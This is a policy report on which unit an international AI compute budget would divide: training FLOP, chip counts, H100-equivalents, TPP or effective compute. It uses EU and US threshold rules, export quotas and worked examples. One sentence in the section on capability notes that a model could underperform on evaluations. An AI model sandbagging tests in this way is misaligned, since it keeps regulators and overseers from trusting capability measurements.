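# Choosing the unit of a compute budget: FLOP, chips or effective compute

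## What would a compute budget divide, and in what units?

A compute budget would limit the computing power, or compute, that countries may use for advanced AI, and set a rule for dividing up the permitted amount. Developers use compute to train and run AI systems. Training builds a model by using data to adjust its parameters, a very large set of numbers. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

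No global compute budget exists. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed one, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafted terms under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described such international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation. In July, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) had to use a hypothetical agreement to discuss when such limits should lapse. In September, 21 countries called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful systems, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026), but neither the United States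 nor China joined them. President Trump rejected a slowdown the same month. The executive who had proposed pacing the technology conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might be out of reach, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

Two schemes partly resemble a compute budget. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for companies, and only for inference, because its authors think a blanket cap would be too harsh on research. A 2025 US export framework, described in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), set caps on each country's imports of advanced chips.

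Any shared budget needs a division rule, which sets the size of each country's share, for example equally per person or according to need or past use. The rule does not specify the unit being divided. Two governments could agree to equal halves and then disagree about whether they had received them, because one was counting chips and the other was counting the computation the chips perform.

People propose budgets for compute because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to ration. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs, with skilled people needed to combine them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so an authority can detect large collections of them, keep them from particular users and quantify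 them. The paper lists redistributing compute across countries as one possible use of that control. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives much the same reasons and adds that the compute used to train frontier systems had doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Both documents correctly call compute quantifiable, but different ways of measuring it give different results.

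### From money to capability

The candidates sit along a chain:

money → chips → operations → effective compute → capability

Each arrow has its own exchange rate, and the rates differ between countries. That is the whole source of the difficulty.

A budget in dollars would buy different amounts of compute in different places and years. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, puts the capital cost of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at $6.4 billion for computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or some $79,000 per H100 equivalent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading machine of 2030 would have two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a speed of 2 × 10^22 operations per second, or about $10,000 per H100 equivalent. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a capital cost and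 the second a hardware cost. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the related point in *Training Compute Thresholds* that cheaper compute lets more actors afford a given training run without changing what the run can produce. Better algorithms do change what it can produce, which is why *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency as separate causes of falling training costs.

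An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI, such as a GPU or one of Google's TPUs. Its basic specification is its speed in FLOP/s, the number of FLOP it can do per second. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an engineering handbook, lists a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s (about 10^15) for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and 312 trillion for the older A100. A limit of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, an example from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), would therefore allow five H100s or sixteen A100s.

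To add up unlike chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by an H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this with 8-bit operations and rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, since it runs twice as fast on the 8-bit ones.

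Counting chips can give quite different results from measuring their computing power. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled to two million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The World Bank's *Compute* found that high-income countries hosted 86% of the world's top 500 high-performance systems in June 2025 but 97% of their capacity. The rest of the world's share was therefore more than four times as large by number of systems as by capacity.

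A chip's speed is still not work done. Heim and Koessler give the example of one A100 running for a week, which comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, but their sum assumes the chip never falls below its peak. Real training runs fall well below it, because chips wait for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a real workload achieves, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs. The conversion is then:

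**FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

A training run on 1,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each, with 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), would perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI uses the same arithmetic for real models whose developers published only their hardware. One version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. At 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

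An inspector who knew the model but not the hardware could estimate the FLOP from the model's size and training data. For the language models now in use, training FLOP is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, counting repeats. The factor of six comes from the operations each parameter requires per token. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which is used to correct the parameters, takes twice as many operations. A model with 100 billion parameters and 5.2 trillion tokens of training data would need the same 3 × 10^24 FLOP as the run above. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

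FLOP is an amount of computation and FLOP/s is a rate, so a treaty could limit either or both. The sample scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) limits both, allowing 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. The limit for running a model is about the theoretical peak of 100,000 H100s. At that speed, those chips would reach the training limit in about 116 days; at 40% utilisation, they would take about 290 days.

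Operations produce more or less capability depending on how well developers use them. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of training compute yields, which depends on methods and data. Researchers express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a new method matches the old one's score with a third of the operations, the gain is 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the resulting definition:

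**Effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency gain**

The gain is always relative to an older method, called the reference algorithm. With a gain of 3, the 90-day run above would count as about 9 × 10^24 effective FLOP, meaning that the reference algorithm would have needed that many real operations to do as well. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated a 7.5-million-fold increase in the effective compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018. The correction is large if Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year, which is very uncertain, is roughly right.

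If choosing an older reference algorithm doubled every country's algorithmic gain, every country's effective compute would double and its share of the total would stay the same. Shares can change when gains are scale-dependent, meaning that they grow with the amount of compute used. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical example of an innovation that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two for a tiny model and ten for an enormous one. Heim and Koessler also point out that researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance should define the gain.

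*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models capability as a function of effective compute, Y = F(AC). C is training compute in FLOP, A is the efficiency multiplier, and Y is the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The paper assumes almost nothing about F except that it is smooth, so doubling effective compute need not double capability. Likewise, a 60% share of the world's effective compute does not translate into a 60% share of anything a user would notice. A capability gap, the difference in what two countries' best systems can do, therefore always needs a stated measure. Time horizon is one, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds another by putting many benchmarks on a single numerical scale.

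Capability is harder to budget directly than compute. Heim and Koessler point out that developers usually know how much compute a run will use before it starts, but can evaluate a model's capabilities only during and after development. Developers could also make a model underperform on the test.

### Three countries, four counts

The figures in this example are invented. Country A has 100,000 new chips, each worth 2.5 H100s, runs them at 40% utilisation and has methods three times as efficient as the reference algorithm. Country B has 200,000 old chips, each worth half an H100, runs them at 30% utilisation and has methods 1.5 times as efficient as the reference algorithm. Country C has 20,000 H100s, runs them at 30% utilisation and uses the reference algorithm. All three train for 90 days, and an H100 again counts as 10^15 FLOP/s.

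| Unit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 (31%) | 200,000 (63%) | 20,000 (6%) |
| H100-equivalents | 250,000 (68%) | 100,000 (27%) | 20,000 (5%) |
| Usable FLOP | 7.8 × 10^26 (74%) | 2.3 × 10^26 (22%) | 0.5 × 10^26 (4%) |
| Effective FLOP | 23.3 × 10^26 (85%) | 3.5 × 10^26 (13%) | 0.5 × 10^26 (2%) |

B leads only in chip count. It falls behind in the other measures mainly because its hardware is slower, since each of A's chips is five times as fast as one of B's. Utilisation adds a third to A's advantage, and efficiency doubles it. A leads C by more, with 5 times as many chips and 50 times as much effective compute.

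A's assumed speed per chip is realistic, since the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. Lower utilisation for a country with weaker chips is also plausible, because Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. But the example gives A every advantage except the number of chips, which need not be the case. If B's efficiency gain were 6 instead of 1.5, its share of effective compute would be 37%, well above its 22% of the FLOP. Moving from physical units to effective compute widens the inequality only when the countries with the most hardware also have the best methods.

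The calculation also works in reverse, from shares of effective compute to shares of physical FLOP. A gets three units of effective compute from each FLOP, B gets one and a half, and C gets one. If the three countries agree on equal thirds of effective compute, they need physical FLOP in the ratio 1/3 to 2/3 to 1. Their physical shares, which give no credit for better algorithms, are therefore 17% for A, 33% for B and 50% for C.

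Dividing physical FLOP equally would instead give A 55% of the effective compute, B 27% and C 18%. If the parties gave each country the same number of chips, of the type it already uses, A would have 85% of the effective compute, the same share it had before the agreement.

C would also lack the chips to use its entitlement. If the total stayed at the table's level of about 10^27 FLOP per 90 days, C would have to raise its stock from 20,000 H100s to about 227,000 to use its half at its present utilisation. A would have to leave more than three-quarters of its capacity idle. The percentages also depend on how efficient each party is relative to the others. If C learned A's methods, the same rule of equal thirds would cut C's portion of the physical FLOP from 50% to 25% and raise B's to 50%.

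## What does a share of training FLOP leave out?

A budget in training FLOP would limit the arithmetic that countries do to build AI models, so the parties would need rules for which arithmetic to count. The EU, California and New York already have such rules, because some of their AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Developers that cross the threshold take on duties such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, but the laws don't limit how much compute they may use. A treaty could borrow the counting rules, but the laws provide no experience of dividing up a total.

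### Counting one training run

Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, each token of training data costs about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of data, and for this model it covered about 15.6 trillion tokens:

**6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP**

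Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) use this total in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They also estimate that fine-tuning the model on about 144 million example conversations of 1,000 tokens each takes 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pre-training compute.

The alternative is to start from chip-hours. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time, or 1.3 billion chip-seconds. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

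The parameter formula would give the same answer only if the developer had used more than 100 trillion tokens, about three times as many as in any of the Commission's other examples. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the reported hours included work other than passing data through the final model. The mismatch is unusually large, since Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 pairs of estimates. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators take the geometric mean. The Commission lets developers choose either method and accepts an error of up to 30%.

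Errors of this size matter little for a threshold meant to pick out the largest models, but they matter more for a share. Suppose two countries have equal budgets and use them up, but one country's method gives totals 1.4 times as high as the other's for the same work. That country then does only 42% of the work, and the other does 58%.

### What the laws include

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced, and so poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines on what counts toward that total are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months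 and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

The American thresholds are ten times higher than the European one. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) put the same definition into New York's RAISE Act. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment in March, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Llama 3 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and below both American ones.

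| Computation | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on shorter, less precise numbers | Count equally | Count, with no weighting; so do integer operations |
| Exploratory and failed experiments | Do not count | No explicit rule |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts, unless the data are public | No explicit rule |
| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Counts | Counts |
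| Training separate reward models | Does not count | No explicit rule |
| Fine-tuning another developer's model | New duties only above one-third of the original's compute | Counts towards the model's total |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Does not count | No explicit rule |

Precision is the simplest of these choices. A developer who trains in 8 bits instead of 16 needs roughly half the H100 time for the same FLOP, and the total under the EU's rule is the same either way. An inspector who estimates FLOP from chip-hours still has to know which precision the developer used, or the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

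Experiments make a much bigger difference. Developers run many smaller trainings to test ideas and prepare for the final run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for less than half of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Commission leaves out computation that improved a model only through lessons its developers learned. That makes sense for a regulator who wants to know how powerful one model is. In a national budget, the same exclusion would leave out most of a country's R&D compute, including the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

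Developers generate synthetic data by computation, often with another AI model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computation for all 100. It exempts synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers may be unable to distinguish them from other public data. A country with a FLOP budget could use that exemption to keep computation from counting toward its budget by publishing the data, though its rivals could then train on them too.

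Generating training data can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, and training on the result about 10^11. A count of the training step alone would have captured less than 0.2% of the work. Erben and colleagues would include the search in the count, because the program produced those positions for its own training and they would be much less useful to a different model.

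Reinforcement learning for language models is similar in some ways. The model attempts problems, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Every attempt takes computation before any adjustment, and a count based on pre-training tokens leaves that computation out. The omission used to be small. Fine-tuning accounted for 1% of the compute for Llama 3 405B, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. All three laws count reinforcement learning, but the EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models, the separate models that score the attempts.

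### Building on someone else's model

Developers can also start from a model that another company has already trained. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

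If post-training took 20% of R1's total training compute, it used a quarter as much as pre-training. Another company that applied the same amount of post-training to DeepSeek's base model would stay under the one-third threshold, even though that stage gave R1 much of its reasoning ability.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a separate covered model. The current California and New York laws count both the original training run and later modifications toward a model's total. But they define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which seems to leave out a company that makes small changes to another company's model, though neither law addresses this case directly. Companies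 that only use such a model or build applications on it are clearly outside New York's definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, raises the same problem and can also spread efficiency gains. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2% as much compute as the model's original training. That figure would not include the compute used to train a stronger model to write the data.

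A treaty would have to specify whose compute budget the original training run counts against. If only the country that performed the run has to count it, later users can build on the model without the run reducing their own budgets. If each user has to count it as well, the same operations are counted many times, and a country that released a model could use up the budgets of other countries that downloaded it. The first rule is more workable, since it at least records computation where it happens, but a country's FLOP total can then badly understate the computation behind its best models.

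### A cap on each run or a yearly total

All the legal thresholds apply to individual models. A treaty could likewise cap each training run or give each country an annual total, and the choice affects who has to give something up.

If the three invented countries from the previous section, with the same chips and utilisation, faced a cap of 10^27 FLOP per run, A would reach the limit in less than four months. B would need more than a year, and C more than five years. In practice the cap would restrict only A, which could still complete three runs of the maximum size every year. It would not reduce any country's overall use of compute.

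A yearly limit of 1.5 × 10^26 total FLOP each would force A to cut its use by 95%, B by 84% and C by 21%. A higher limit might not affect C. But a limit on total use would apply whether the FLOP went into a hundred small runs or one large one.

A per-run measure can miss growth in a company's total computing capacity. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI reports, so a regulator who looked only at those two runs would have seen a decline. Yet the company's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At 40% utilisation, half of that year-end capacity could perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for eleven runs at a 10^27 limit.

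Per-run caps also depend on what counts as one run. A developer could train several models separately, keep each below the limit and then merge their parameters into one model. The Commission prevents this by adding up the compute used to train the merged models. This rule may be too strict, since Erben and colleagues note that a merged model's capabilities do not rise in proportion to the combined compute.

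A yearly total avoids some of these disputes if it covers all final runs, failed runs and experiments. If it covered only final runs, a country could keep most of its R&D outside the budget, and developers would have a reason to call a run experimental for as long as possible. Small omissions would matter too. To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute. That is reasonable when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but in a national budget it could leave almost a fifth of the total uncounted.

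Full coverage would be hard to verify. An inspector can check the parameters and tokens of one famous model, but not of thousands of small experiments at hundreds of laboratories. For nearly all of those, the inspector would probably have to rely on chip-hours and an assumed utilisation. The treaty could exempt jobs below a minimum size, but developers might then split larger jobs to qualify.

### Computing at the time of use

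Even a complete count of R&D compute would leave out inference. Inference takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each input or output token, or about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token for Llama 3 405B. At that rate, the model's inference compute would exceed its pre-training compute after about 47 trillion tokens. A service that processed 1,000 tokens a day for each of a billion users would reach that number in 47 days. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that total inference compute for a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

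Some inference compute goes to serving more users, but extra inference can also make a model perform better. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, and a developer can have a model make many attempts and select the best one. If a model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, the answer takes at least 100 times as much compute, but the model's training FLOP stays the same. Two countries could run identical models and get different results on hard problems because one had enough compute to let the model work for longer.

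The line between training and inference is also hard to enforce. Generating synthetic data and making attempts in reinforcement learning are technically inference, although they serve training. A country with a budget that covered only training would have an incentive to describe that work as ordinary use, and the same chips could be doing either.

There is little public evidence on how developers divide their compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI based its more detailed breakdown for 2024 on reports of OpenAI's spending and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. If final training runs were still a minority of R&D compute in 2025, they used less than about a quarter of OpenAI's total, and a budget that counted only those runs would have missed the rest.

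For the other leading developers, total capacity is better known. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are about 1.6 million for Google DeepMind (with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million), 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These figures cover research, training and inference together. OpenAI's even split may not hold elsewhere, since a company with fewer customers can devote more of its chips to research.

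### Who gains from counting FLOP

FLOP does have advantages as a unit. A run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is the same size on Nvidia, Google or Huawei chips, whether old or new. The unit therefore favours no manufacturer, and having many slow processors does not reduce a country's share. It also measures use rather than possession, so chips that sit idle or are used for weather forecasting add nothing to a country's training total, and a country can build up reserve capacity without using up its allowance.

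Erben and colleagues add that outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check training FLOP without seeing proprietary information. Training compute also tracks capability to some extent. In their data on 231 language models, those trained with more compute generally made smaller errors in predicting text. They consider training compute the best proxy for capability available before a model's release, but warn that the relationship has weakened as developers rely more on post-training and inference.

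Whether a FLOP budget is neutral between chips depends on how inspectors count. If they assumed 50% utilisation everywhere, a country that achieved only 30% would have 1.7 times as many FLOP counted against its budget as it had performed. The parameter method avoids this error, but only for runs whose size and data the inspector knows. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter that prompts further scrutiny, so a regulator who catches a harmless model can look again. A budget doesn't allow for that review, because the FLOP count itself determines what each country may do.

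Equal shares of training FLOP would be most useful to the countries with the most efficient methods, which may not be the ones with the most chips. Epoch AI describes Chinese and open-model companies as "compute-poor", and reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. If DeepSeek and OpenAI had the same FLOP allowance, a lead in efficiency would matter more than it does now.

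Leaving out inference would instead favor countries with many chips, such as the United States. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates together used about six million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and all five belong to American companies. Under a training-only budget, the United States could move chips from training to inference and keep benefiting from them, which a country with few chips could not do. Leaving out experiments as well would probably create the largest distortion, because experiments and inference together accounted for most of OpenAI's compute.

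Countries that build on other people's models gain too, including some with very little hardware. The invented country C can perform about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. It would need slightly more than that to pre-train a model the size of Llama 3 405B and then post-train it at R1's scale. If C could download the pre-trained model, it could do the post-training about five times in those 90 days. This advantage would last only as long as developers elsewhere kept releasing models that C was free to modify.

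## What does a share of chips measure?

A budget for hardware would cover the experiments, failed runs and inference that a training budget can leave out, but it would not measure how heavily each country uses its chips. The parties would need a way to add up different kinds of chips. They would also have to agree on which country each chip belongs to, because a chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a company from a third.

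### Three ways to count hardware

The simplest method is to count chips, whatever their speed. H100-equivalents and TPP both adjust for speed, but their results can differ. To calculate H100-equivalents, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, Epoch AI, 2025) uses each chip's speed in its fastest number format of at least 8 bits. TPP uses whichever format gives the highest product of speed and bit length, including 4-bit formats.

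The table combines manufacturers' specifications with conversions from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk (a newsletter on Chinese technology), and *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by CSIS (a Washington think tank).

| One chip of this type | H100-equivalents | TPP relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1 |
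| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The MI250X, an older chip, handles 8-bit numbers no faster than 16-bit ones, unlike the H100, so its performance relative to the H100 is half as high when measured in H100-equivalents as when measured in TPP. The GB300 is about as fast as the B200 at 8 bits but much faster at 4 bits, which raises its TPP. A country that bought GB300s for training in 8 or 16 bits would use about two-thirds more of a TPP quota than with the same number of B200s, for little extra training speed.

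Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* that switching every rating to a new reference chip leaves the relative results unchanged, so the choice of the H100 is harmless. Switching to a different number format, however, can change those results.

A cap on the number of chips would allow more computing power as chips improved. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance of AI hardware has doubled every 1.9 years. At that rate, a country that always replaced its chips with the newest ones could gain about 44% in computing power each year without adding any chips. Manufacturers would also have a reason to put more silicon into each package. The B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C each already contain two processor dies but are sold as one chip.

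If a cap counted chips, only countries that can buy the newest ones would get the full benefit. By ChinaTalk's figures, a 910C has about 0.77 times the rated computing power of an H100. With a cap of 50,000 chips each, a country using B200s would have 125,000 H100-equivalents and a country using 910Cs about 38,000. If the cap were 50,000 H100-equivalents instead, the country using 910Cs could install 65,000 of them and have the same rated computing power as the other. It would still have to pay for more buildings, cables and electricity.

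### The American country quotas

The United States came close to imposing national hardware budgets in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, an export control written by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The United States had not negotiated these limits with those countries.

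The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, made up Tier 1 and could import chips almost freely. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, whose applications BIS would deny by default. Tier 2 included every other country, among them India, Israel, Switzerland, Yemen and NATO members such as Poland, Greece and Portugal.

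Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the quota for each Tier 2 country as 790 million TPP. CSIS converts this to 49,901 H100s, which would have cost about $1.25 billion. Every country in the tier got the same quota, regardless of population, and it had to last through 2027. BIS would approve licences by default until a country had used up its quota, and then refuse them. A government that gave the United States certain assurances could double its quota. BIS counted only exports from 1 January 2025, so chips a country already had did not use up its quota.

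Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without reducing the country's quota. This exemption would have spared universities and small companies a lot of paperwork, but thirty buyers who each used all of it could have imported more in one year than the national quota allowed in three.

Approved companies had separate limits. Companies based in Tier 1 could apply to install chips in Tier 2 with no fixed ceiling, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in Tier 1 and could put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Companies based in Tier 2 could apply for their own allocations, which CSIS puts at up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents per company by the end of 2027. None of these chips would count against the host country's quota, according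 to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

The exceptions could have been much larger than the quota. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). With approval, it could have put 7% of them, or 350,000, in a single Tier 2 country while keeping ownership. That is seven times the national quota.

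According to CSIS, the rule aimed to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10^26 FLOP of training. The quota alone would not have prevented a run of that size, because one developer using all of a country's 49,901 H100s in a single cluster at 40% utilisation could have done 10^26 FLOP in about 59 days. A limit on hardware restricts how often a country can train such a model, but the country can still train one given enough time.

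### A fixed quota in a growing world

CSIS's main technical criticism was that the quota would shrink as chips improved. It calculated that 50,000 H100s' worth of TPP would cover only about 22,000 B200s, 13,000 GB300s or 6,400 of the chips expected in 2027. These falling numbers are a little misleading, because each smaller batch of newer chips has the same rated computing power as the 50,000 H100s and would probably need less electricity and space.

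A country with a fixed quota of chips mainly loses ground relative to everyone else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so one country's quota fell from about 0.75% of the stock to 0.25% in twelve months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew that fast in 2026 and 2027, the same quota would be about 0.04% of it by the end of 2027.

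A quota set as a percentage of the world's stock would avoid this. The rule already set its limits for Tier 1 companies as percentages, so those limits would have grown with the companies, but it gave the countries hosting their data centres a fixed number. The parties to a treaty that aims to hold down the total may want a fixed number, but it becomes unfair when it applies to only some of them and the rest keep growing.

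CSIS also warned that Tier 2 countries might respond by developing mid-level AI technology together, outside American control. This was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier.

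### Chips designed around the limits

American controls on sales to China have lasted longer, and they show how manufacturers respond to a rating. In ChinaTalk's account, the October 2022 controls restricted chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but almost the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. Chinese customers bought about 240,000 of them before the United States restricted them too, a year after the first controls, by tightening the limit on arithmetic speed.

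Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H100 or H200 but very fast memory. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, or only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference.

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. A model with 50 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 50 gigabytes. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 3,350. We can therefore roughly estimate that, for a single user, the H20 can produce about 80 tokens per second and the H100 about 67. The arithmetic for each token takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so nearly all the time goes to reading the parameters.

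When many users share a chip, it can read the parameters once and use them for everyone, so arithmetic speed matters more. By the same calculation, the H20 loses its lead at about 44 simultaneous users, and with 100 users the H100 is more than twice as fast. The calculation leaves out the memory each conversation needs, and including it would favour the H20. Which chip is better depends on the work, so no single conversion rate between them can be right for every country.

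The gap between the two kinds of rating is also growing. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A budget in H100-equivalents would have left out much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

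In January 2026 the United States adopted a rule allowing case-by-case approval of exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 trillion bytes per second. Nvidia's H200 fits within both limits. Because the rule limits both ratings, a designer can no longer make up for slow arithmetic with unlimited memory speed. The rule also limited the total TPP of each product shipped to China to half the total that American customers had received of the same product.

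That last limit is a relative quota, but it depends on American demand for one chip, not on the size of the frontier. It may never have been the main constraint. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. That is fewer than the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single Tier 2 country.

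### Rated speed and delivered speed

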